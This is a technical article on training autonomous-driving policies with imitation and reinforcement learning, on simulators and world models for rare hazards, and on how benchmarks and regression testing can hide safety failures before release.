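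Training on harder data and adding a reward both reduced failures, and the benefits partly overlapped. With the full training set, MGAIL failed on 7.28 percent of the hardest segments and BC-SAC on 3.72 percent, so the reward alone roughly halved the failures. Selecting hard data lowered MGAIL's rate to 4.21 percent without any reward. Selecting hard data also accounts for some of BC-SAC's lost progress. With the full training set, BC-SAC covered 95 percent of the human driver's distance, though the figure varied widely between runs.

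The full-data results also suggest that the reward made easy driving worse. Both imitation methods failed less often on the unselected set than on the hardest half, as expected. BC-SAC failed more often, at 3.35 percent on the unselected set compared with 2.64 percent on the hardest half, and so did the reward-only policy, at 6.66 percent compared with 4.12 percent. This comparison is rough because the two test sets come from different recordings. But a policy that drives too slowly could well fail more in ordinary traffic, at least in a simulator where the car behind never brakes.

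### Hit by a recording

BC-SAC's simulator uses log replay, so other road users can't react to the policy. Lu and colleagues examined 80 failures from difficult scenarios, 40 from each method:

| Kind of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed road user hit the car after it left its recorded path | 15 | 6 |
| Clipped something at the side | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
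| Moved into another lane wrongly | 7 | 0 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |

If all the collisions in the first row were simulator artefacts, and the same shares held for the hardest 1 percent, the true failure rates there would be about 1.6 percent for BC-SAC and 3.6 percent for MGAIL. The reward would then have cut failures by 55 percent instead of 38. But some of those collisions could happen on a road. In one example, the reward-only policy slowed down in a junction and a car hit it from behind. A real driver in that car would probably have braked, but perhaps not in time.

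The same flaw affects training. The policy can be penalized for slowing down with good reason because the replayed car behind it doesn't slow down too. A driver who gave way to the human in the recording will also give way to the policy, even if the policy hesitates or never signals that it intends to go, so the policy can't learn to negotiate from such examples. Log replay is most reliable near the recorded path, but rewards encourage the policy to leave it.

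The seven lane errors have a different cause. The reward has no term for lanes, so a policy can gain clearance from one vehicle by moving into the path of another. The graded penalty should discourage this once the second vehicle is within a metre, but by then it may be too late to move back.

### Practice in scenes rebuilt from cameras

BC-SAC receives lists of vehicles and road lines, so its simulator doesn't need to produce images. An end-to-end model that takes camera images needs a simulator that can produce camera views from new positions. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can quickly draw from other viewpoints.

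The team, from Huazhong University and Horizon Robotics, started with 2,000 hours of human driving. The model first learned to recognize roads and vehicles, then to imitate the drivers. Finally, the researchers rebuilt 4,305 clips of risky situations in dense traffic, using 3,968 for practice and 337 for testing. The model lost reward for hitting a moving or fixed object, or for straying too far from the human driver's path or heading. Any of these events ended the run, because the rebuilt images become unreliable afterwards.

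RAD collided in 8.9 percent of the test scenes, compared with 27.0 percent for the best of three other imitation-trained models. A fairer comparison is with RAD's own network trained on imitation alone, which collided in 22.9 percent. The reduction is then 61 percent, or about 47 of the 337 scenes. Gao and colleagues also varied the mix of updates:

| Reward updates per imitation update | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from human path | Jerk when braking or accelerating |
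|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 22.9% | 0.238 m | 3.9 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.274 m | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.257 m | 4.5 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.323 m | 5.3 |
| Reward only | 14.3% | 0.345 m | 4.2 |

Four to one may not be the best ratio. Its result differs from that of eight to one by only 12 scenes, and the researchers report their final result on the same scenes they used to compare ratios. The more reliable finding is that a mixture beat either method alone, as it did at Waymo.

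When RAD used a collision penalty without extra guidance, the policy collided in 24.9 percent of scenes, slightly more than with imitation alone. A single penalty at the end of a run doesn't indicate which of the earlier actions was wrong. The researchers therefore added a direction to each penalty. If the collision was ahead, training made braking more likely, and if an obstacle was on the left, it made steering right more likely. Most of RAD's improvement depended on combining this directional guidance with the reward.

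Other road users in RAD also move as they did in the log. The rebuilt scenes are weakest for pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk, and for low light and views that the cameras never recorded. A pedestrian stepping out at night from behind a parked car combines all three, so RAD's results are weak evidence about this case.

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to learning from a single score. One network, trained on about 50,000 hours of driving, proposes 32 paths, and a second network learns from rewards to choose among them. The second network has an easier task because it only has to rate paths, not produce them. Simulated practice also takes less computation because the simulator doesn't draw new camera images. It shifts and rotates the overhead map of features that the network has already computed from the recorded images.

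In 512 risky clips, RAD-2 collided in 23.4 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for the imitation baseline, and at-fault collisions fell from 26.4 to 9.2 percent. The comparison may favour RAD-2, because the team chose the clips by running its own imitation-trained planner on recordings and keeping those that went badly. But collisions also fell from 50.9 to 25.0 percent on a separate benchmark of 256 rebuilt scenes. RAD collided in 28.1 percent of these scenes, three times its rate on its own test, so collision rates from different sets of difficult scenes can't be compared.

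Gao and colleagues also drove RAD-2 in city traffic and reported that it seemed safer and smoother, but that impression is much weaker evidence than a count of collisions or takeovers.

### Making the hard cases

All of these methods start from recorded situations. A reward can teach the policy to respond better to a pedestrian who steps into the road, but only if this happens during training. Developers can create such events in a simulator or alter recordings to include them.

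*RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used the CARLA simulator to generate 13 kinds of dangerous event, including jaywalking, sudden cut-ins and near-collisions. Its simulated data also included a larger share of some ordinary conditions than the real data, with night scenes at 41 percent instead of 12 and turns at 54 percent instead of 11. The policy learned by imitating a skilled simulated driver, so this method adds examples without adding a reward.

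Mixing these examples into the training data of an older planner, VAD, reduced its path error in difficult scenes by only about 1 percent. The gains were larger for a planner built on a language model. Its prompt included the city and whether each scene was real or simulated, and another component accounted for where the cameras were mounted. On real recordings classified as difficult, this planner's path error fell by 48.1 percent, and the share of its plans that overlapped another road user fell by 45.8 percent.

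These tests were all open-loop. Xiao and colleagues define difficult scenes largely by weather and lighting, and the results are stronger evidence of better planning at night and in rain than of better handling of emergencies. The simulated driver also knew the exact position and intent of every road user, so the policy may have learned to brake for people it can't see.

*World Engine* (2026), from the OpenDriveLab group at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, describes a way to create hazards from a developer's own driving logs. The system uses the pre-trained policy to find recorded scenes where that policy is likely to fail. It rebuilds them as realistic interactive scenes, generates variations in which traffic behaves differently, and refines the policy on them with reinforcement learning. This fills a gap in RAD's method, because the altered traffic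 can do things that nobody recorded. It also adds a source of error, since generated drivers may be reckless in ways that real drivers aren't, and the policy would learn to guard against that behavior. OpenDriveLab's *WorldEngine*, the public code release, describes the system as validated in production. Judging that claim would require takeover or collision rates from cars with and without the extra training.

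### Learning from unsafe paths

A policy can also learn from bad examples without practising in a simulator. Imitation alone penalizes a deviation towards a pedestrian no more than an equal deviation away from her. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this with a method called NegWAM.

For each recorded scene, a program searches a library of 16,000 paths for ones that stay close to the human's but get a safety score of zero, for instance because they hit something or leave the road. It keeps those that are on average 0.3 to 1.0 metres from the human path. About 86 percent of training scenes have at least one. Training then adds a penalty for planning too close to an unsafe path:

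$$\ell=\max(0.9\,a-d,\;0)$$

Here $a$ is the distance between the unsafe path and the human's, and $d$ is the distance between the unsafe path and the policy's plan. If the unsafe path is 0.8 metres from the human's, the penalty applies to any plan within 0.72 metres of the unsafe path, so a plan identical to the human's isn't penalized. A second objective trains the network to rate the human path above the unsafe ones in the same scene.

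On NAVSIM's difficult test set, the score rose from 37.7 to 40.4 out of 100. Extra training without the unsafe paths accounted for 0.5 points of the gain. The improvement came mainly from staying on the road. In the first stage of the test, the score for staying within the drivable area rose from 88.7 to 94.4, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 96.8 to 96.6. The 40.4 came from the best of the settings tried on this test set, and the others scored between 39.0 and 39.8.

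In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, the overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6. The whole gain came from easy scenes, where the score rose from 64.0 to 81.7. It fell from 16.1 to 14.2 in hard scenes and from 12.6 to 10.8 in extreme ones, a pattern Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. One likely reason is that the unsafe paths all lie within a metre of good driving at recorded positions. They show the car where the safe region ends but not what to do once it has left that region.

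### Simulators that imagine safe endings

Some developers want to replace rebuilt scenes with a world model, a network that generates what the camera will see next from the current view and a planned path. It can show reactions that no log contains, but its predictions depend on its training data. Driving datasets contain almost no collisions, and the close calls in them were usually resolved because somebody reacted in time, so a model trained on them learns to predict that dangerous situations end safely.

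Yang, Chitta and colleagues had already observed in *ReSim* that world models trained on expert driving struggle to represent dangerous behaviour. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured how much this matters. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos in which the recording car was about to crash. For each video, they gave two well-known world models, Vista and GEM, a single frame and the path the car took, but not the movements of other road users.

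When started half a second before the crash, Vista generated a collision in 9 percent of the scenes and GEM in 12 percent. At that point, a car travelling at 50 km/h would have been about 7 metres from the impact. The models most often avoided the crash by making the car slow down or stop, even though the path it was given did neither. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace and the gap never closed, or the other vehicle faded from view. In one scene, a van crossing in front of the car vanished.

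A policy that practised in such a simulator could learn to take fatal risks. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 for a collision and adds 0.1 for not braking. Driving on towards a pedestrian who is certain to be hit should score −0.9, while stopping scores zero. If the simulator produces the collision only 9 percent of the time, driving on scores +0.01 on average, slightly better than stopping.

These world models hide collisions that should happen, whereas log replay can exaggerate collisions when the car departs from the recording. The log-replay simulators in BC-SAC and RAD register a collision whenever two outlines overlap, so an imminent crash can't vanish.

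To correct this, the researchers propose also training on real accident videos. They combined roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving video and clips from an accident dataset. They also gave extra weight to the parts of each image that contain other road users, because training would otherwise concentrate on the road and buildings, which fill most of the picture. Half a second before impact, the corrected model generated a collision in 86 percent of the scenes.

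It also generated more false collisions. In 50 safe clips from the same accident dataset, it produced a collision in four (8 percent), while the other models each produced one (2 percent). On ordinary driving from another dataset, no model exceeded 1 percent, but even that rate could matter. If one candidate path in 1,000 really led to a crash, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about ten false collisions for each real one. A policy penalized for those false collisions could become too cautious.

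The researchers tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes, two planners each proposed a path, and only one path was acceptable. Choosing with the corrected model gave a score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for a perfect choice. They also used recordings from a research van approaching a pedestrian dummy, sometimes hidden behind a parked vehicle. After the dummy began to cross, the corrected model chose to brake at all 30 moments tested, while Vista did so at 30 percent of them. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista always correctly chose to continue, while the corrected model chose to brake too early in 10 percent of cases.

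A human drove the van in all six of those trials, at low speed, and the model only evaluated the recordings afterwards. The model takes 23 seconds to generate a short video, which is too slow for use while driving. Using it for training is more plausible, since a million videos would take about 6,400 hours on one graphics processor, and a large developer could divide that work among many. But the study tested only the choice between finished paths, and whether a policy trained in the corrected model would drive more safely is still unknown.

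### When the reward is wrong

Good driving rewards are hard to write. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight simple checks for common mistakes and found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons: the aims of driving conflict with one another, and the right balance between them depends on the place, the weather and the kind of road.

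Under BC-SAC's collision penalty, a car passing a row of parked vans with 70 centimetres to spare loses 0.3 at each step. If it takes one second to pass, it loses 4.5 in total before discounting. At half the speed, which is how a careful driver would pass, it loses 9. If it stops before the vans, it loses nothing. The reward therefore favours rushing past or stopping, and only imitation encourages the car to pass slowly and carefully.

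RAD's reward also discourages large evasive manoeuvres, which some emergencies require. Straying too far from the human driver's path brings a penalty and ends the run, even if the car swerved to avoid someone. This limit keeps the car where the rebuilt images are reliable.

Developers can easily miss such mistakes if they look only at the total score. Yang and colleagues warn that a combined score can rise because the policy exploits its easiest component, and that developers usually set the components' weights by hand. They recommend examining each component separately. NegWAM's total safety-related score, for example, rose while its collision component stayed flat.

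Over-caution shows up in measures of progress, but an average can hide it. Gao and colleagues tested RAD-2 with different parts of its training removed. The collision rates in the table come from risky clips, and the progress figures come from 512 other clips that tested whether the car would keep moving.

| Training | Collisions | Average progress | Clips in which the car covered the full human distance |
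|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 97.0% | 51.6% |
| Path generator tuned with rewards | 28.7% | 95.5% | 39.1% |
| Same, plus more imitation | 40.3% | 97.3% | 52.7% |
| Only the path-choosing network trained with rewards | 33.7% | 98.7% | 72.8% |
| Full RAD-2 | 23.4% | 98.8% | 73.6% |

Tuning the path generator nearly halved collisions and reduced average progress by only 1.5 percentage points, but the car covered the full distance in far fewer clips. More imitation restored its progress but brought back many of the collisions. The full system did better on both collisions and progress, so a car can become safer without becoming more cautious. However, training only on dangerous clips again made the car less efficient, because it had no practice at recognizing when it was safe to go.

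The obvious remedy is to reward progress too. In BC-SAC, a small progress reward made the car cover noticeably more distance without much loss of safety, while a large one made its driving worse. RAD-2 discourages rushing by giving the full reward only when the car covers 105 to 110 percent of the human driver's distance, and reducing it on either side of that range. The target is still slightly faster than the human driver, which may suit a hesitant planner but seems unsuitable for a street full of parked vans.

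## Testing hard cases before release

A collision rate means little unless one knows which scenes produced it, as RAD's results on different test sets showed. An assessor who has to decide whether a model is ready for release can follow five steps:

1. Choose the cases: past failures, other hard cases and a random sample of ordinary driving.
2. Keep the cases apart from the training data by time and place.
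3. Let the model drive them closed-loop, several times each.
4. Report the results by type and difficulty, with counts as well as percentages.
5. Compare each case with the previous version's result, and count the cases that the new version breaks.

### Choosing cases and keeping them apart

The test should include past failures, but developers usually train the model on them too, and in that case a pass shows only that the model has learned those examples. The assessor also needs hard cases that are new to the model, and can make some by altering recordings or simulated scenes.

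Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, built families of cases that differ in one measured quantity, such as the width of a gap between two parked cars. The car should drive through the wide gaps and stop at the narrow ones, so each family tests for excessive caution as well as recklessness. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a safe scene and find the road user whose behaviour kept it safe, for instance a driver who waited at a junction. They then simulate what happens if that driver doesn't wait. In long simulations, their method caused collisions in 22.7 percent of cases, compared with 12.3 percent for the best earlier method, and kept traffic closer to its recorded paths.

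An altered case may be impossible for any driver. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) checked for this in *Fail2Drive*, a set of unfamiliar hazards in the CARLA simulator, by testing a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's internal data. The driver succeeded on 95 percent of the unfamiliar routes.

Splitting segments at random can put nearly identical scenes in both the training and test sets, because two segments from the same drive may show the same parked van in the same light. *Efficient World-Model Planning via Physics-Guided Search Distillation* (2026) avoids this by splitting its data by recording session. A stricter split holds back whole cities for testing, as Waymo did with some of the cities in WOD-E2E, its public dataset of rare situations. To separate the data by time as well, the assessor can test only on recordings made after the last training recording.

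An overall score can hide weak results on the hardest cases. *DriveMA* (2026) reports a WOD-E2E score of 8.06 for one of its models, but 7.25 on a subset of difficult scenes that Waymo picked by hand. Results for classes with few scenarios should include counts. The test set in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) has ten scenarios for each of eight classes of interaction, so a single failure changes that class's pass rate by 10 percentage points.

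### When the closer plan is more dangerous

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second, and somebody is slowly pushing a bicycle across the road 26 metres ahead of its bumper. The recorded driver braked at 2 m/s² and stopped after 25 metres. Plan A brakes at 1.8 m/s² and plan B at 2.5 m/s². The table gives the distance each has covered.

| Time | Human | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
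| 1 s | 9.0 m | 9.1 m | 8.8 m |
| 2 s | 16.0 m | 16.4 m | 15.0 m |
| 3 s | 21.0 m | 21.9 m | 18.8 m |
| 4 s | 24.0 m | 25.6 m | 20.0 m |
| 5 s | 25.0 m | 27.5 m | 20.0 m |
| Average distance from the human path | | 1.1 m | 2.5 m |

Plan A has less than half the path error of plan B, but a car following plan A hits the person after about 4.2 seconds, at 9 km/h. A car following plan B stops 6 metres short of the person.

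Path error also poorly predicts how well whole models drive relative to one another. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models. The rank correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. With seven models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. Scaling studies show a similar mismatch between the two measures. In NVIDIA's study, path error kept falling after simulated driving had stopped improving.

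*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) examined safety directly, using 151 scenes from WOD-E2E. It left out scenes with an obviously uncertain future, scenes in which the human just held a constant speed, and scenes with serious camera errors. Annotators saw each planner's path and the human's path drawn on the camera images, and judged whether the planner's path added a danger that the human's didn't have. AI agents then sorted the dangers into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the results.

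| Planner | Average path error over 5 seconds | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner closest to the human paths added the most threats, so small differences in path error can't rank planners by safety. Because the planners' path errors differ by only 18 centimetres, the result doesn't mean that imitating people more closely makes a planner dangerous. For any one planner, larger errors tended to go with more threats.

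I am also cautious about the 65 percent figure because about half of it comes from scenes flagged for low-quality driving, a category that can overlap with the others, and because no planner actually drove. The three annotators from the research team agreed on the labels in 79 percent of scenes, while two outsiders with less training were less consistent. I put more weight on the collision column, where the order is the same and the meaning is clearer.

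### What the public benchmarks can detect

WOD-E2E has 4,021 segments. At a critical moment in each scored segment, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A plan gets the full rating $s_{\text{rater}}$ of a path if it stays inside a box around that path, and less outside it:

$$s=s_{\text{rater}}\times 0.1^{\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\;0\right)}$$

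$\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's lengthways and sideways distances from the rated path, and the two $\tau$'s are the limits of the box. The benchmark uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at 3 and 5 seconds, and gives a score of at least 4.

At 10 metres a second, the box extends about 3.8 metres ahead and behind at 3 seconds, and 6.8 metres at 5 seconds. Both plans in the bicycle example fit inside the box around the human path, so if raters gave that path a 10, both plans score 10, including the one that hits the person. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, where 40 percent of plans in the highest band of rater scores still added a threat.

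NAVSIM's first version scores a 4-second plan from a recorded position, using log replay:

$$\text{score}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of progress ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$) and comfort ($C$). Plan A reaches the person just after the 4 seconds end, so it would probably fail the time-to-collision check and lose 5 of the 12 points, when it should lose all 12.

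The second version adds a stage. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, rendered camera views from positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was 4 seconds later. The model plans again from these views, and the views nearest to where its first plan ended count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Across 83 planners, this score explained 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop simulation scores, compared with 70 percent for one stage. Cao and colleagues don't claim that it predicts performance on real roads.

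*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduces interPlan, a benchmark that adds hazards such as jaywalkers, accident sites and roadworks to recorded scenes. The planner being tested drives among cars that react to it. The benchmark has a limited number of scenarios, designed by hand or by simple rules, and the planner receives a list of objects instead of camera images.

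In Bench2Drive, a model drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator using its own sensors. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. Bulat and colleagues report a CARLA test with this kind of score in which two parked cars blocked the way. A model that pushed through, touching the cars, averaged 52.2, while models that stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. Bench2Drive's separate comfort score has a similar flaw. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues found in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) that it mostly measures how long the car stands still.

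| Benchmark | Can detect | Cannot detect | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | A wrong manoeuvre in a real, rare event | Growing errors; dangerous differences of a few metres | Unclear, since the top scores are bunched |
| NAVSIM v1 | A collision or road departure within 4 seconds | Growing errors; other drivers' reactions | Almost none |
| NAVSIM v2, difficult set | Poor recovery from a shifted position | Errors that build up over many rounds of planning | A lot |
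| interPlan | Poor decisions around unusual hazards | A pedestrian the cameras miss | A lot |
| Bench2Drive | Failures that develop over a whole short route | Performance on real streets or with unfamiliar hazards | Some |

NAVSIM v1 is the benchmark closest to saturation. *WTR-Drive* (2026) reached 94.66 in November, and the recorded human driving scores 94.8, according to *TerraTransfer++* (2026). The model's collision score of 99.21 implies at-fault collisions in at least 95 of the 12,146 test scenes, whereas the human driver had none. The model made up points by covering more distance, so its similar overall score doesn't show that it is as safe as the human driver.

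Models have passed the human score of 90.3 given in *SimWAM* (2026) on the ordinary test set of NAVSIM v2. *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.1 for its model. But this set has only the first of the two stages, and Cao and colleagues discourage its use. The CodeWAM model scored 50.6 on the difficult two-stage set. The leaderboard's best score in March was 56.6, by a rule-based planner that was given every road user's true position. These scores look worse than they are because the scores for the two stages are multiplied, so a model with 75 in each would get 56.

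The best published WOD-E2E score is 8.135, which Seo and Joa (2026) reported in October in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. The ten best earlier methods scored between 7.84 and 8.079. No method can reach 10, because raters gave even the best path in some scenes as little as 6. On Bench2Drive, Wang and colleagues list a highest driving score of 89.15, but the model that achieved it finished only 70 percent of the routes without an infraction. On interPlan, *RAD-LAD* (2026), which is unrelated to RAD, scored 74.

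### Reactive traffic and log replay

A reactive simulator replaces log replay's recorded drivers with a program, usually the Intelligent Driver Model, that follows the lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. This removes many of log replay's false collisions, but the simulated traffic drives by a simple rule.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check on nuPlan, the dataset behind both interPlan and NAVSIM. Repeating the human driver's recorded path scores 93.53 when the surrounding traffic is also replayed, but 80.32 when that traffic is reactive. The score drops because the reactive cars move differently from those in the recording, and the repeated path can't adjust to them.

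The choice between log replay and reactive traffic can reverse a ranking. On Test14-hard, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) lists the learned Diffusion Planner at 75.99 in log replay and 69.22 with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner whose failures defined that test set, rises from 65.08 to 75.19. It may benefit from planning with the same driver model that moves the reactive cars.

An assessor should run both log-replay and reactive-traffic simulations and examine the cases where their results differ. In log replay, other cars repeat their recorded movements, so the system may collide with one whose driver would have braked in reality. In reactive traffic, the system may pass only because a simulated driver always gives way. Neither kind of simulation covers pedestrians well. In NAVSIM v2, for example, pedestrians follow their recorded paths even when the other cars react.

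### Measuring a simulator's realism

The most direct check is to give the same model a real scene and its simulated copy, then compare what it does. Cao and colleagues did this with a planner trained only on real images. Its planning score was 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on rendered versions of them, although its score for labelling roads and vehicles fell further, from 46.0 to 37.6. From the shifted positions, its planning score dropped to 44.2. No real photographs exist for those positions, so the comparison can't be repeated there. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the planner because its labelling hardly got worse at the shifted positions, which is a reasonable inference from indirect evidence.

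Waymo introduced its World Model in February 2026. The company says the model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera images and data from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It can reportedly simulate a tornado, an elephant or a truck facing the wrong way, and turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Engineers can also replay an event with a different action, for instance to find out whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead.

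Waymo's claim that the model has "the highest level of realism to date" is based on internal benchmarks, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, also relies on its own tests but gives a number. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, said its simulator scored 99.7 percent in paired tests of whether a vehicle drives the same way in simulation and in reality.

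Even if Waabi's figure is right, an average may reveal little about emergencies. Suppose it is an average over scenes, 1 percent of which are emergencies. A simulator that matched reality perfectly in ordinary driving, but only 70 percent of the time in emergencies, would still score 99.7 percent. Such a gap is plausible, given how often Vista and GEM failed to produce imminent crashes. A developer can test for it by staging the same emergency on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian, and in simulation.

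Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models will lead to deaths.

### Counting what an update breaks

Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, added reinforcement learning to a model of the same design as SimLingo, which learned by imitation. Their Bench2Drive results show how an average can hide a regression:

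| Skill | SimLingo | CLEAR, same base model |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 54.0% | 56.8% |
| Overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
| Emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| Average | 67.0% | 68.6% |

The average rose by 1.6 points, but the model got worse at emergency braking and obeying signs. If this were an update to cars on the road, the higher average would not justify releasing it.

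Percentages for each class still don't show which cases changed. In the hypothetical comparison below, both versions drove the same 1,000 hard cases.

| Type of case | Cases | Old version passes | New version passes | Fixed | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from behind a parked car | 100 | 85 | 77 | 4 | 12 |
| All others | 900 | 815 | 843 | 56 | 28 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 920 | 60 | 40 |

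If the update had made no real difference, each changed case would be equally likely to have improved or worsened. A split of at least 60 to 40 in favour of the new version would then happen about 3 percent of the time, and a split of at least 12 to 4 against it in the pedestrian cases about 4 percent of the time. The evidence that the update worsened performance in pedestrian cases is therefore almost as strong as the evidence that it helped overall, provided the assessor chose to examine pedestrian cases before seeing the results.

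Published comparisons often leave out how many scenes a new method fixed and how many it broke. In closed-loop tests, Seo and Joa raised the number of scenes passed from 252 to 262 out of 300. The probability of getting such a result by luck is about one in a thousand if their method fixed ten scenes and broke none, but about one in seven if it fixed 40 and broke 30.

Some cases pass on one run and fail on another with the same model. Running the old version twice shows how many do this, and any case whose result changes should be run several more times. Related cases also tend to fail together, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) therefore calculates its margins of error over groups of related scenes.

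### How a test set wears out

A test set becomes less reliable when a developer keeps using it to choose between versions, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 500 cases, and each has a true pass rate of 90 percent. If their failures are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.5 percent by luck, and the developer will release that version and report an improvement that doesn't exist.

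Developers can also build the test's scoring formula into the planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that PDM-Closed chooses its path with a copy of the benchmark's metric. Chen and colleagues likewise rank candidate paths with a formula modelled on NAVSIM's. This is a legitimate way to plan, but the score is then weaker evidence about any danger the formula leaves out.

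The clearest sign that a test has become less useful is that models do worse on new cases of similar difficulty. CARLA benchmarks typically test models on the kinds of scenario they trained on, so Gerstenecker and colleagues paired familiar routes with routes that had the same location and traffic but one unfamiliar feature. Across seven models, the success rate was an average of 22.8 percent lower on the unfamiliar routes. SimLingo's fell from 79 to 55 percent.

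Some of the failures are hard to explain except as memorization. Several models drove into trucks or hay bales that blocked the whole road. When the obstacle was a wall, usually with a picture of a road on it, the four strongest models' scores fell from nearly perfect to zero. One of the four had lidar, which can detect a wall regardless of the picture on it.

Waymo slows overfitting to the WOD-E2E test set by keeping the labels hidden and limiting each entrant to six submissions every 30 days. A company can do the same internally by having a separate team hold the test cases and report only how many pass in each class. Once engineers have looked at a failure in detail, that case should move to the regression set, and a new one from a later recording should replace it.

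## Detecting failures in vehicles on the road

New test cases come mostly from cars already in service, so a developer has to notice when one of those cars drives badly. Crashes are easy to notice, but a car that passes within 20 centimetres of a pedestrian may finish its trip normally, and nobody at the company will watch the recording unless something draws attention to it.

### Signals and what they miss

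| Signal | Source | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | A supervising driver | Errors that the driver overlooks or tolerates |
| Hard braking or swerving | Motion sensors | Cases where the car should have braked and didn't |
| Near miss | Software that measures gaps between tracked road users | Close calls with people the car never detected |
| Disagreement with a background model | A second model, or the driving model while a human drives | Mistakes that both make |
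| Request to remote staff | A car that can't decide how to continue | Confident mistakes |
| Rider complaint | Passengers | Errors on empty trips, and danger to people outside that riders don't see |
| Report from police, a school or the public | People near the car | Errors on quiet roads, or ones that look normal from outside |

Hard braking is easy to measure but difficult to interpret, because the car may have prevented a crash or reacted to a shadow. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's 2026 rules for test fleets, requires companies to report details that help engineers tell which happened. These include the type of object that triggered the braking (or "no recognized object"), its distance and its closing speed.

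A car approaching a stationary object $d$ metres away at speed $v$ has to brake at $v^2/2d$ to avoid it. At 10 metres a second and a distance of 20 metres, that is 2.5 m/s², so a car that braked at 6 m/s² braked much harder than necessary. At the same speed and a distance of 8 metres, the car needed to brake hard, at 6.25 m/s², and engineers should check whether it could have started braking earlier.

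A large fleet produces more signals than people can review, so engineers have to group them and decide which groups to examine first. Likely harm is a better guide than the number of complaints, even though engineers have to estimate it from few cases. A thousand riders may complain about clumsy parking, while there is only one report of a car failing to give way at a crossing.

### Supervised consumer fleets

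Carmakers have far more cars on the road than robotaxi companies but can't upload everything the cars record. If a car has eight cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second, an hour of driving produces 18 gigabytes of video. A million such cars driving an hour a day would produce 18 petabytes a day. Software in the car therefore has to select which moments to send.

In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said its engineers had written 221 triggers, small programs that mark a moment for upload. One looked for disagreement between camera and radar, and another for objects whose detection flickered on and off. Tesla also ran new networks in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where they made predictions but did not control the car. The team collected the networks' mistakes, added corrected examples to the training data and repeated the process seven times. Tesla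 was still training on difficult examples from customers' cars in 2026, according to its release notes for version 14.3.

The Chinese carmaker NIO announced a similar idea in 2021. Its car computer had four processors, one reserved for learning from the fleet and from the individual driver. A spare processor can run a background model without slowing the driving model.

Triggers can miss relevant events, just as hand-written rules for searching old recordings can, but a miss matters more in a car. A developer can search stored logs again with a better rule, but can't recover footage that the car has overwritten.

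### Bias in the logs

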